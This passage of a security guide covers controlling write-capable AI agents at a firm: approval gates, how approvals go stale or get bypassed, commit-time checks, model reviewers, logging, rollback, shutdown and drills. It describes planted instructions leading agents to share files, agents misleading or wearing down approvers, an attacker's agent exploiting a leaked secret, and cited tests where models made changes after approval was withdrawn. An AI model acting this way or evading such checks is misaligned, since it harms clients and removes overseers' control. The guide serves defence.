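An attacker can exploit the same gap. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as tricking an agent into choosing the attacker's product from several valid options. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes a related case, in which the user tells the agent to make a payment according to a document that an attacker wrote. It finds that four independently built systems leave much the same few cases unsolved, and treats these as a general limit of information-flow control.

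Free text is even harder to check. If the agent writes that a delayed project is on schedule, a rule about folders, recipients or sources won't catch the error. Somebody who knows the project would have to read the report before it goes to the client.

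## Requiring a person's approval for consequential actions

An approval gate holds an action until an authorised person accepts or refuses it. A person can judge things that a policy check can't, such as whether a report describes a project correctly. But people can carefully review only a limited number of requests, so the firm first has to decide which actions should wait for approval.

### Which actions should wait

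The decision depends mainly on whether the firm can undo an action and how many files or people it affects:

| Action | Can the firm undo it? | Reach | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a file | Yes, until somebody relies on it | One new file | Proceed |
| Edit a file | Yes, from the version history | Everyone who uses the file | Proceed and notify its owner |
| Share a file inside the firm | Mostly, though colleagues may have read it | A few colleagues | Proceed and notify its owner |
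| Edit more than 20 files in one job | Yes, but slowly | Everyone who uses those files | Wait for one person |
| Delete a file | Only for a limited period | Everyone who uses the file | Wait for one person |
| Share a file outside the firm | No, if the recipient keeps a copy | One outsider | Wait for one person |
| Change permissions | Only for the future | Everything the permission covers | Wait for two people |

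An action needs more approval when it is larger or more permanent. Sharing a whole folder with an outsider or deleting content irreversibly should require approval from two people. The 20-file limit should apply to the whole job, because an agent may split its edits into several batches.

Microsoft recommends extra approval for deletions, exports and privilege changes. An export can take data out of the firm's control, so the firm should treat it like an external share.

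In a normal month, the reporting agent can create its 12 reports and edit the tracker without waiting for approval. To make its 12 invitations to clients wait for the project manager, the firm would have to change its sharing rule to escalate all of them. If she spends five minutes reading each report before approving the invitation, the reviews take an hour a month. She might also notice a wrong number of hours in a report, which none of the automatic rules would catch.

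### How much approving the firm can do

Suppose each of the firm's 50 agents makes 8 writes a day, and a person needs 30 seconds to decide on each:

```
50 agents × 8 writes          = 400 requests a day
400 requests × 30 seconds     = 3 hours 20 minutes

5% of 400 requests            = 20 requests a day
20 requests × 30 seconds      = 10 minutes
```

Requiring approval for every action would take up nearly half of one person's working day, but requiring it for 5 per cent of actions is manageable, especially if each request goes to someone who knows the files.

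Thirty seconds is a reasonable assumption for a short request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports median decision times of 16 to 39 seconds, depending on how much the approver saw. At 39 seconds each, 400 requests would take 4 hours 20 minutes and 20 would take 13 minutes. Reading a whole report takes longer, and so does returning to other work after an interruption.

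### How often people approve requests they should refuse

Anthropic's users approved 93 per cent of their coding agent's permission prompts, according to tianpan.co (2026), a personal blog. Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The figure alone doesn't prove that its users were careless, because a perfect reviewer would have approved the same share if 93 per cent of the requests were harmless.

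An experiment can measure mistakes directly, because the researchers know which requests are unsafe. Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each from a simulated agent. Half of the requests broke the user's original instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
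| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact values in the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The values, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Unsafe approvals were less common when approvers had more information. The benefit of stating the combined effect is less certain. The adjusted estimate was a reduction in unsafe approvals of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

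Even with the best prompt, people approved about 24 per cent of the unsafe requests. If two people decided independently at that rate, both would approve an unsafe request about 6 per cent of the time. But they would see the same screen, and each might rely on the other to be careful, so the joint approval rate would probably be between 6 and 24 per cent.

It is harder to say whether attention falls as the number of prompts rises. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, of which 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Yan compared three ways of asking for permission:

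| Design | Average prompts per person | Prompts for unrequested actions that people approved |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about every action | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| A model decides which actions need a prompt | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| The user writes rules in advance | 10.9 | 66.8% |

Fewer prompts didn't make people better at refusing. The designs also differed in other ways, so the table can't isolate the effect of the number of prompts. People in the last group saw a prompt only if they had set their own rule to "ask", as they did for 114 of their 140 rules. Sessions in these two experiments lasted roughly 10 to 20 minutes, too short to show what happens after months of approving requests. The participants had no real files or money at stake.

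There is better evidence that too many prompts lead people to turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, actions were approved automatically, a setting some users had enabled to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. These reports can't show how common the problem is, because people rarely report sessions that go well.

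The firm could use reusable approvals with narrow limits to reduce the number of prompts. For example, the project manager could let the agent replace draft reports in one folder until the end of September.

The firm can also test whether its approvers catch bad requests. An administrator could occasionally send a test request that the approver ought to refuse, such as a report addressed to the wrong client, with the final API call disabled so that nothing is sent. If approvers accept many of these, the firm should send them fewer requests or improve the approval prompts.

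### What makes an approval sound

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) argue in *Approve What, Exactly?* that an approval offers protection only if a compromised agent cannot produce it and it applies to exactly the action that runs. European payment rules similarly tie the code that authorises an online payment to the amount and the payee. The customer must be able to see both, and changing either makes the code invalid.

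For the firm's agents, a sound approval meets these requirements:

- The approver sees the real object, recipient and change, taken from the call by trusted code.
- The request arrives through a channel in which the agent can't write or answer, such as a separate app.
- The approval covers only the exact values that the approver saw.
- It works once and expires soon afterwards if the agent hasn't used it.
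- If nobody answers, or the approval system breaks down, the action doesn't run.
- A person who requests a high-risk action can't approve it.

To tie an approval to exact values, the gateway puts the call into a standard form and calculates a hash, a short string that changes if any of the values change. It stores the hash with the approval. Before sending the call to the platform, it recalculates the hash and refuses the call if the hashes differ.

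The hash should also cover the file's content, because an agent could replace the text without changing the filename. In an example from UT Austin slides, a teacher approves publishing a make-up quiz. The approval lists the student, the opening and closing times and a hash of the questions. It also requires that the quiz is still unpublished and that nobody has attempted it.

A request and an approval need different time limits. The seventh client's report can wait until the end of the day for the project manager, but her approval needs to last only a few minutes because the gateway can act on it immediately. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends telling approvers what happens if they don't respond, and has the agent pause in that case. The reporting agent should also leave the report marked as undelivered in the tracker.

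The project manager can both start the monthly job and approve its 12 invitations, because she is checking the agent's work and each report goes to one known contact. If she asked an agent to give an outsider access to the whole site, two other people would have to approve it. Otherwise, an employee could use an agent to make a change that nobody else had seen.

Existing products don't always meet these requirements. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten systems for running agents. They could test eight for whether the call that ran could differ from the one a person had approved, and in four it could. None of the ten produced a record that an outside party could verify. The researchers also built a competing design, but a buyer can check for changes after approval by approving a test call, changing one value and seeing whether the changed call fails.

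A compromised agent may try to mislead approvers or wear them down with repeated requests, so the firm should also limit how many requests each agent can have awaiting approval.

### What the approver should see

Many coding agents write the text of their own approval prompts, so the user approves a summary that may not match the command. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) proposes a property called consent integrity to prevent this. A program outside the agent intercepts the real action, determines its effects and writes the prompt. The prompt may also include the agent's own explanation, labelled as unverified. If the program can't determine what an action does, it reports this and holds the action until a person decides.

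Weng built a prototype that flags computer commands for the user and tested it on two public collections. The first had 1,330 commands that misuse ordinary programs, and the prototype flagged 90.0 per cent of them. But two-thirds of those warnings were only that the prototype couldn't inspect the command, which doesn't help the user much in deciding whether to approve it. The second collection had 28,798 examples of normal use, and the prototype marked 87.0 per cent of them as impossible to inspect.

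These results reflect a trade-off, because the prototype lets some actions by trusted programs pass without a prompt. Trusting more programs would mean fewer needless prompts, but more harmful commands would pass unnoticed. Weng's tests left out parts of the design. They assumed that every action went through the prototype and that the agent couldn't interfere with the prompt, and they involved no human approvers.

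The firm's task should be easier, because a cloud API call is more explicit than a computer command. An invitation in Microsoft Graph contains the file's identifier, the recipient and the role, so trusted code can look up the file's name and show it to the approver with the recipient and role. The task becomes harder again if the agent can run its own code.

An accurate display of one call can still leave out an earlier mistake. Suppose the agent copies figures from the eighth client's folder into the seventh client's report. The invitation has the right file and the right recipient, so the project manager would see nothing wrong with it. Software that records which files the agent read can add the missing fact:

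```
SHARE ONE FILE OUTSIDE THE FIRM

File:             client-07-september.txt, version 3
Recipient:        contact@client-07.example (listed contact)
Access:           Read, sign-in required
Change from Aug:  Hours 58 → 64, new summary
Sources:          38 files for client 7, 1 file for client 8
Agent:            Monthly client reports
Started by:       Project manager
Answer before:    17:00

Agent's explanation (unchecked): "September report, ready to send."
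```

The line of sources gives her a reason to open the report and probably refuse the request.

Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks sources in this way, and it detected 89.2 per cent of 120 violations in their tests. When they used it to block actions, the share of unsafe actions that one agent carried out fell from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent. An approver would get no warning of the violations it missed, so a request without a warning may still be unsafe.

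### What can change after an approval

Suppose the project manager approves the seventh client's report at 10:00, and the gateway sends the invitation at 10:05. Several things could change in those five minutes:

- A colleague could paste internal notes into the report.
- If the recipient is a group, someone could add a member.
- The project manager could withdraw her approval.
- An administrator could remove the agent's access to the folder.

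The call might still look the same because it contains the same file identifier and recipient. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers can exploit an old "allow" decision if a system checks permissions only when it starts.

*Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this problem stale consent and tests a solution called EffectGuard. EffectGuard works out the result of an action without carrying it out, and a person approves that result. EffectGuard works out the result again immediately before the action runs, and stops the action if it would go further than the person approved. The test used 1,377 actions that language models had proposed in four simulated settings. Approving the tool, the session or the arguments let an unsafe, broader action through in 7.8 per cent of cases. EffectGuard let none through and didn't block any harmless ones. That rate of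 7.8 per cent depends on how the simulated systems worked, so it could be very different on real platforms.

### Commit-time authorisation

A check just before the write still leaves a short gap in which something can change. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, removes the gap by making the check part of the write. The method, called commit-time authorisation, works as follows:

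1. The agent proposes an exact action.
2. Software called CommitGate collects signed statements from the systems responsible for the facts. For example, the approval service confirms that an approval is still valid, and the file service gives the file's current version.
3. CommitGate looks for one complete justification. The approval must be valid and cover this exact action. The facts behind it must still be true, earlier steps must be finished, and nobody may have cancelled the task.
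4. The service that holds the data checks the justification and makes the change in one indivisible operation, so nothing can change in between.

A single approval has to meet every condition. Suppose the project manager approves version 7 of a report, and a colleague then edits it to make version 8. A director approves version 8 but later withdraws that approval. A simple check might let the agent share version 8 because one approval is still valid (the manager's) and somebody approved the current version (the director). CommitGate refuses because neither approval is both still valid and for version 8.

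If one service holds the approvals and another holds the data, the approval service issues a single-use reservation for the exact action, with an expiry time. The data service marks the reservation as used in the same operation as the write. Withdrawing an approval doesn't cancel a reservation already issued, so reservations should expire quickly.

The problem has occurred in released products. Santos-Grueiro found 17 security advisories for it in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, and the makers have since fixed all the faults. In 12 of them, the product did something that the approval hadn't covered. In the other 5, an approval remained in force after something it depended on had changed. Thirteen of the 17 concern OpenClaw, so the count can't show how common such faults are in other products.

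In the main experiment, five models worked through 18 tasks under instructions to make a change only while its approval and conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. The agents received no notice, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent finished the task with an unauthorised change:

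| Model | No notice | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Claude Fable 5 has fewer runs because Anthropic's API refused many of the requests. The first column makes the models look more at fault than they were, because in 22 of the 36 runs the agent had no way to discover the change. A notice helped every model, while the status tool helped only the models that used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and Qwen never did.

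An owner can also withdraw an approval after the agent's last check, so the service needs its own check. Santos-Grueiro compared several kinds of check on 12 authorised and 12 unauthorised actions. All 12 unauthorised actions went through with no check, and 9 went through with a separate check of the data just before the write. With the full check inside the write, no unauthorised actions went through and all 12 authorised actions succeeded.

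A test with the LangChain framework gave a similar result. LangChain doesn't check again between an approval and the action, so when the owner changed something in between, LangChain carried out all 28 writes without valid approval. CommitGate refused all 28 in matching runs. It added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds.

The tasks were artificial, and the protection works only if every write passes through the check and the policy lists every fact that matters. A policy can also list too many facts. In some tests, an approval covered a whole record, so a change to a field the agent hadn't read caused a refusal. Any colleague's edit would cancel an approval tied to the whole tracker, so the firm should tie each approval to the cells the agent will change.

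The firm can't add this check to SharePoint's own code, but its gateway can check the approval, file and recipient immediately before each call, which reduces the gap to a fraction of a second. If the platform supports the HTTP If-Match header for that call, the gateway can also specify the expected version, and the platform will refuse the call if the file has changed.

The client's link to an externally shared report opens the current version, so the client would also see any edits made after the invitation. The gateway should therefore share a copy of the approved version that neither the agent nor the staff can edit.

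### Using other models as approvers

The firm could reduce the work further by having several agents review actions with moderate stakes, and adding a person when the stakes are high. The benefit depends on how often the reviewing models make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three models misses 10 per cent of bad requests. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss 0.1 per cent of bad requests. If they share a weakness, all three could miss as many as 10 per cent, which is no better than using one model.

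Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 models from nine companies as approvers of an agent's actions. The models caught 30 per cent of attacks when they saw the agent's own description of an action, and 98 per cent when they saw a description that trusted code had generated from the call itself. They also refused 16 per cent of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material.

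In one case, all 15 models approved a harmful request based on the agent's description, and all 15 refused it when they saw the card. If each model had independently missed 70 per cent of attacks, all 15 would miss the same one only about 0.5 per cent of the time. Kodathala and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, but it shows how models from different companies can fail together when they all receive the same misleading text, and better information helped far more than adding reviewers would have.

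Other evidence on models as approvers is mixed. In Yan's study, Claude Sonnet 5 decided which of the 18 actions needed a person's approval, and it escalated all 7 that went beyond the user's request. People then approved 46.1 per cent of those prompts, so the model caught more of these actions than people did. But *Approval Integrity and Recovery in LLM Answer Publication* (2026) compared a live system's answer-checking model with human judgements and found that the model approved nearly everything. Claude Code's Auto mode, which also relies on a model's judgement, would have allowed the largest share of attacks in the earlier comparison of policy checks.

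The six agencies describe one scenario in which an agent invents an output after a partial failure and the agents that receive it accept it as true. An agent that reviews another agent's work and relies on that agent's summary could similarly repeat its mistake. If both agents read the same project documents, an instruction planted in one of those documents could influence them both.

The firm can make shared mistakes less likely by using a reviewing model from a different supplier and giving it the trusted card without the agent's explanation. The reviewer should have no write access. It should be able to refuse a request or pass it to a person, but not approve an action that the firm's table reserves for people. If the reviewer is too lenient, an external share or a permission change will still wait for a person to review it.

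## Recording, undoing and stopping what an agent does

Some harmful actions will get past both the policy check and the human approver. The firm then has to find out what the agent changed, stop it from changing more, and repair the damage.

### What a log entry needs

Microsoft recommends that logs capture the agent's identity, role and scope, the resource and action, the time, and any user the agent acted for. It also recommends correlation IDs, which link the agent's request to the tool call and the change on the platform. The firm should also log the approval and the previous value, because it can't reverse an edit without knowing what was there before.

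| Question | Fields |
|---|---|
| Who authorised the change? | The person who started the job, and the rule or approval that allowed the call |
| Under which identity and scope? | The agent's identity, the scope in its token, and its role on the file or site |
| What did it change? | The platform, the file and the exact cells or fields |
| What was there before? | The old value or version, and the new one |
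| What else did the job do? | The time, and an identifier that all the job's calls share |

Suppose the tracker shows 64 hours for the seventh client and the reporting agent changes this to 46. A useless entry for that edit looks like this:

```
30 Sept 2026, 10:04   Project manager modified tracker.xlsx
```

A good entry looks like this:

```
Time:           30 Sept 2026, 10:04:17 UTC
Job:            September reports, call 13
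Started by:     Project manager
Agent:          Monthly client reports (own identity)
Allowed by:     Rule 2 (writing); no approval required
Scope:          Files.SelectedOperations.Selected
Role:           "write" on the tracker
Object:         tracker.xlsx, client 7, Hours
Before:         64 (file version 211)
After:          46 (file version 212)
Result:         Accepted by SharePoint
```

When an agent edits content using an employee's delegated access, the log entry often names only the employee. If she didn't make the edit, the firm may have to stop every agent that uses her sign-in, because the entry doesn't identify which one did. An entry that names only the agent is also incomplete, because it doesn't show who started the job.

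The gateway should write the log, because it receives each call and can identify which rule allowed it. It should also record refused calls and the files the agent read, so that an investigator can trace a bad action to a planted instruction. For edits to whole documents, the log needs only a version number, which avoids storing a second copy of confidential text. Logging only the model's answers is not enough. Microsoft calls such a record "useless for forensics" because it leaves out the tool calls and permissions.

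The agent must not be able to edit the log. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents have no write access to logs, and that any request to delete log records require a person's approval. The firm should also keep the platform's own record of file changes and compare it with the gateway's log. If SharePoint shows a change by the reporting agent that is missing from the gateway's log, someone is probably using the agent's credential outside the gateway.

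### What to watch for

The reporting agent does the same work every month, so unusual activity is easy to define:

| Signal | Normal | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 25 calls that write or share | More than 30 in a run |
| Recipients | The 12 listed contacts | Any other address |
| Permissions | Read access for each contact to one report | Any other change, including to the agent's own permissions |
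| Location | One project site | An attempt to reach another site |
| Time | The two-hour monthly run | A call at any other time |
| Route | Every change appears in the gateway's log | A change that appears only in SharePoint's record |

The alerts should include attempts that the policy check refused. If the check stops the agent from sharing the documents folder with an outsider, no data has leaked, but the planted instruction is still on the site and the agent will read it again next month. Someone has to find and remove the document that contains it.

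A general assistant has no fixed routine, so the firm would have to compare the assistant's activity with its past behaviour. Microsoft's Entra ID Protection does some of this for agent identities. Microsoft says it detects six types of risk, including access to unfamiliar resources, sudden increases in sign-ins and failed access attempts. Microsoft calls these detections "offline", meaning Entra makes them after the event, so they may come too late to stop a fast bulk edit. The feature is in preview and requires a premium licence.

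More alerts also mean more false alarms. If 1 per cent of the firm's 400 daily writes triggered a false alarm, the administrator would get four a day. A person may take too long to investigate each one. Nitin Pillai of the security company Appgate said at a conference in December that manual responses might be too slow to prevent data theft, according to MeriTalk's *AI Agents Could Become Agencies’ ‘Most Dangerous Insider Threat,’ Experts Warn*. Appgate has a commercial interest in that view because it is developing an automatic "kill switch" for agents. Pillai also said that organisations could keep a person in charge of shutdowns for critical systems, where a false alarm might stop essential work.

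The gateway should automatically pause all of the reporting agent's writes when an alert fires. A false alarm would at worst delay a report. Automatically disabling an agent account would be more disruptive. Microsoft says that when an administrator disables an account and then re-enables it, the account typically takes 15 minutes to work again in SharePoint and Teams, and 35 to 40 minutes in Exchange.

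### Detection or restriction

Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of Zenity, which sells security software for agents, emphasizes detection. He argues that companies' permission systems relied on people giving up when information was hard to find, which agents don't do. John (2026) quotes this argument in a Fortune report, *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, and explains that Microsoft 365 Copilot shows employees only the files they have permission to open, but old group memberships and company-wide sharing often let them open far more than anyone intended.

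In another part of the interview, quoted by the business news site People Matters, Bargury compares trying to keep sensitive data away from agents to "a game of Whac-a-Mole". He advises companies to assume that agents will find the data or misread what a user wants, and to focus on detecting this and reacting fast.

In its advice on least privilege, Microsoft recommends that organisations narrow their agents' permissions, and have logging and monitoring in place, before they give agents more to do. This position overlaps with Bargury's, since Microsoft recommends monitoring as well as restriction and Bargury recommends several layers of defence. Zenity also advertises "hard boundaries" for agents built on a Microsoft service.

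Restrictions can fail without anyone noticing. John reports that in February 2026 Microsoft acknowledged a coding error that had let Copilot Chat summarise emails labelled confidential, despite data-loss rules meant to prevent this. The emails were in users' own Sent Items and Drafts folders, so the error didn't necessarily show users anyone else's mail, but it bypassed a control that administrators were relying on. Restrictions also can't cover access that nobody knows about, such as a token in an old file, or stop an agent from misusing a permission its task requires.

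Detection can't prevent damage that happens before the response. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) describes an attack that Microsoft disclosed in November. An attacker's AI agent searched public code on GitHub, found a leaked application secret and used it to sign in to Entra. Five minutes after starting the search, it began taking data from Azure Key Vault, which stores passwords and keys. Some of its requests failed because they used the wrong API version, and it corrected them in about 28 seconds. An alert after 10 minutes would have been too late to prevent the theft.

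For an agent that writes, restriction should come first because it limits the damage done before anyone responds. At 5 writes a second, an agent that runs for 15 minutes can change 4,500 files on the project site. With the narrow grants described earlier, it can change only the tracker and the 12 new reports, however late the alert comes. Bargury's argument is stronger for a general assistant with an employee's full access, which is harder to restrict. His examples also mostly concern agents that reveal information to the wrong staff. The cause in those cases may be years of careless sharing, which the firm can't correct in a week.

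Both approaches can miss the change from 64 hours to 46, because the agent has permission to edit that cell and one edit isn't unusual. To catch it, the firm needs the comparison with timesheets or a person who knows the project.

### Undoing each kind of write

| Write | How to undo it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Create a file | Delete it | Copies, and decisions people made after reading it |
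| Edit a file | Restore an earlier version | Anything people did with the wrong version |
| Delete a file | Recover it during the soft-delete period, or from a backup | Work lost while it was missing, or since the last backup |
| Share a file | Remove the permission and every link the agent created | Copies the recipient saved |
| Change permissions | Restore the previous list from the log | Anything people read or changed in the meantime |
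| Send a message | Send a correction | The original, in the recipient's mailbox |

Version history is the quickest way to undo a bad edit, if the last good version still exists. At 5 saves a second, an agent could use up a 500-version limit in 100 seconds. A rate limit on saves to each file would prevent this.

Soft delete lets the firm undo a deletion for a fixed period before the platform destroys the data. It protects against an agent only if the agent can't also empty the recycle bin or shorten the period. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended its 48-hour window to cover API deletions. That would be long enough to recover a missing database, which customers notice immediately, but too short for a client report that nobody opens until the following month.

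The period the firm needs therefore depends on how long a mistake could go unnoticed:

```
retention period > time until somebody notices + time to restore the data
```

If a client questions September's hours only after receiving October's report, the firm needs versions and backups that go back more than a month. If an agent prepares annual accounts, the firm may need them to go back more than a year. The administrator should look up each platform's current version limit, soft-delete period and backup period, and add them to the agent's inventory entry. If any of these is too short for the agent's work, the administrator should extend it or set up a separate backup.

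The firm should keep backups in a separate account that neither the agent's identity nor its blueprint can reach. If an agent can sign in to the backup system, an attacker could use a planted instruction or a stolen token to destroy both the original and the copy. The firm should also keep copies from several dates, because the latest backup may already contain the agent's mistakes.

To stop sharing a file, the administrator has to remove every link and every direct permission, since deleting one may leave the other in place. Disabling an outsider's guest account may not end access immediately, because Microsoft's system for cutting off tokens early doesn't support guests. If the recipient has already downloaded the file, the firm can only tell the client whose data it contains and ask the recipient to delete it.

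After a bulk edit, the firm can restore files in this order:

1. Stop the agent, so that it can't overwrite the repaired files.
2. Use the log to list every file it changed and the version before its first bad write.
3. If nobody else has edited a file since, have a script restore that version.
4. If a colleague has edited it, ask someone who knows the file to combine the good changes.
5. Compare the restored files with the recorded versions and open a sample of them.

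The script should run under a recovery identity that no agent can use. Otherwise the firm would have to re-enable the faulty agent's access to repair what the agent did.

### Stopping an agent

The shutdown starts with the action that works fastest:

1. **End the session.** Stop the running job and have the gateway refuse every call from the agent, including calls waiting in a queue.
2. **Disable the identity.** This prevents the agent from getting new tokens. If the agent works under an employee's sign-in, block the agent from acting for users. Disable the employee's account too if someone may have stolen her credentials.
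3. **Revoke grants and refresh tokens.** A refresh token lets an application get new access tokens without asking the user to sign in again. Remove the agent's consents and its roles on particular sites and files as well.
4. **Rotate shared credentials.** Replace the blueprint's certificate, and any password or key the agent could have read.
5. **Check what else the agent created.** Look for sharing links, scheduled jobs, servers, credentials and other agents.

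An administrator disables the agent's identity before revoking its refresh tokens because the agent could otherwise sign in again and get new ones. Microsoft uses the same order for a compromised user account and then disables the user's devices. An administrator can now do the first two steps on screen. EntraDiff's *Users Revoke Access* (2026), an unofficial record of changes to Microsoft's documentation, shows that in June Microsoft added instructions to clear "Account enabled" and then select "Revoke sessions".

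Step 4 covers the blueprint because its agents share its credentials. An attacker may also have added a credential. Datadog Security Labs, the research team of a monitoring software company, warns that such a credential would work for the blueprint's agents in any tenant. The administrator should therefore replace the known credential and delete any unknown ones. If there is any doubt, disabling the blueprint is safer, although this stops all its agents.

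Deleting a password from a file doesn't make the password safe. In a test described by Help Net Security, researchers at GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, hid nine credentials in a simulated GitHub project. Whenever the AI agent they tested investigated the project, it began searching within 13 seconds and found eight of them. It recovered one of these, a key that a developer had removed in the next saved change, from the project's history. The model declined to use the credentials, but an attacker's agent might use them.

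For step 5, the blueprint's management page lists all the agent identities made from it, according to Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization*. The administrator should compare that list with the inventory. The log will show what the agent created through the gateway, and a search of the platform's records may find things the agent created by another route. The firm should leave the disabled identity in place until the investigation ends, because deleting it triggers an automatic clean-up of related objects. Microsoft has added soft delete for agent identities, which gives some protection if someone deletes one too early.

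Sometimes the firm knows that an agent is causing damage but doesn't know which one. Microsoft describes how to temporarily block all agent sign-ins in the tenant using three Conditional Access policies. It recommends running the policies in report-only mode first, which shows what they would block without blocking it. The firm should do that test well before an emergency, since the policies would stop all 50 agents.

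### How long an issued token still works

Disabling an identity doesn't always end the access it already has. An access token is valid for one hour by default, and a service that checks only the expiry time will accept it until then. Microsoft's continuous access evaluation lets Entra signal services to reject a token before it expires, but both the service and the program using the token have to support this feature.

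| What the firm does | Whose token it is | How long it may still work |
|---|---|---|
| Disables the account or revokes its sessions | A user or agent account, with continuous access evaluation | Up to 15 minutes |
| Disables the account or revokes its sessions | A user or agent account, without it | Until it expires, by default after 1 hour |
| Disables the application's identity | A supported application calling Microsoft Graph | Microsoft describes the cut-off as instant |
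| Disables the application's identity | An application calling a service without this support | Until it expires |
| Changes a group membership or Conditional Access policy | A user account | Up to a day |

Tokens that support continuous access evaluation can last up to 28 hours, because Microsoft relies on revocation to end them early. If an administrator tries to stop an agent account by removing it from a group, the removal might therefore not take effect for up to a day, and the agent could keep changing files in the meantime. Revoking the account's sessions makes the removal take effect sooner.

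Continuous access evaluation is more limited for applications than for users. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, it covers only calls to Graph, and only from applications that an organisation uses for its own business. It excludes managed identities, whose credentials Azure handles automatically. The firm should test whether its agent identities get the fast cut-off, and plan for a one-hour delay until it knows. Microsoft says that in Power Platform, its set of tools for building business applications, only the Dataverse database supports continuous access evaluation.

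Real delays may be shorter than these limits. Insinuator (2026), a security blog, describes Fabian Bader's tests of 15 events that might end access to Graph. Some ordinary tokens also stopped working early, for example when he disabled or deleted the account. Bader measured each event only once, so the firm shouldn't count on the same result.

Some products also issue their own session after the user signs in through Entra. Entra can't revoke that session, so the administrator has to end it in the product. The gateway's block in step 1 doesn't depend on a token expiring, but it doesn't stop a thief who has copied the token and can use it elsewhere.

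### A drill before launch

Microsoft recommends practising shutdown and recovery as regularly as a team tests its product's features. The firm should practise on a copy of the project site, with test addresses in place of the clients' real ones. The person on duty shouldn't know when the drill will start, or the measured detection time will be shorter than it would be in a real incident.

The drill has three parts. In the first, a tester plants an instruction in a project document telling the agent to share the documents folder with an outsider. If the model ignores the instruction, the policy check hasn't been tested, so the tester should also send the forbidden call directly to the gateway. In the second, the tester asks the agent to send the seventh client's report to the eighth client's contact.

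The third part is a bulk edit. The tester first runs it with all controls on, and the rate limit should stop it after 40 calls. The tester then gives a test agent write access to all 5,000 copied files and removes the rate limit, to find out how quickly the firm could respond if both controls failed:

| Time | Event | Files changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent starts changing 5 files a second | 0 |
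| 10:10 | The person on duty sees the alert | 3,000 |
| 10:15 | The agent's last write succeeds | 4,500 |

Those 15 minutes leave 4,500 files to restore. At one minute each, restoring them by hand would take 75 hours. A script that restored 5 files a second would finish in 15 minutes, apart from files that colleagues had edited since. If there were 90 of those, sorting them out at five minutes each would add 7.5 hours.

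The table assumes that writing stops as soon as the administrator disables the agent. If the agent's token continues to work, the damage grows:

| Extra time the token works | Total time | Changed on the project site | Changed with access to the whole tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 minutes | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| 15 minutes | 30 minutes | All 5,000 | 9,000 |
| 1 hour | 75 minutes | All 5,000 | 22,500 |

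The firm should decide what counts as a pass before the drill starts:

| Test | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | The gateway refuses the call, and someone sees the alert within 10 minutes | The platform receives the call, or nobody notices the attempt |
| Wrong recipient | The gateway refuses the call | The wrong contact receives an invitation |
| Bulk edit, controls on | No more than 40 calls go through | The 41st call succeeds |
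| Bulk edit, controls off | Detection within 10 minutes and no successful writes after 15 | Either limit is missed |
| Shutdown | The platform refuses the old token, and the agent can't get a new one | Either token works |
| Recovery | Every file is correct by the end of the next working day, with colleagues' later edits intact | A file is missing or wrong, or a good edit is lost |
| Log | An investigator can identify the job, the agent and the old value for every change | Any change is unexplained |

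If any part of the drill fails, the firm should delay the launch, fix the cause and repeat the whole drill, because a change to one control can break another. It should also run the bulk edit at night at least once. If nobody looks at the alerts until morning, an agent that works overnight needs an automatic pause.

### Widening access in stages

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving agents more access and independence in phases, and taking it back when they fail. The reporting agent could go through four stages:

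1. It works on a copy of the site and sends reports to test addresses.
2. It creates reports on the real site, and an employee checks and shares them.
3. It shares reports with one client, and the project manager approves each invitation.
4. It shares reports with all 12 clients, with the same approval.

The firm should repeat the drill before each stage that gives the agent more access, and before connecting another system, adding a site or a new kind of write, or changing the model. A new model may respond differently to the same planted instruction. The test cases have to change with the access. If the agent gains the customer database, for example, the bulk edit should cover its 8,000 records, and the firm has to show that it can restore those too.

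An agent that causes an incident should go back to the last stage it completed safely. If the reporting agent sent a report to the wrong client, it could go back to drafting reports for an employee to share. Clients would still get their reports while the firm found out why the gateway and the project manager had both let the invitation through.
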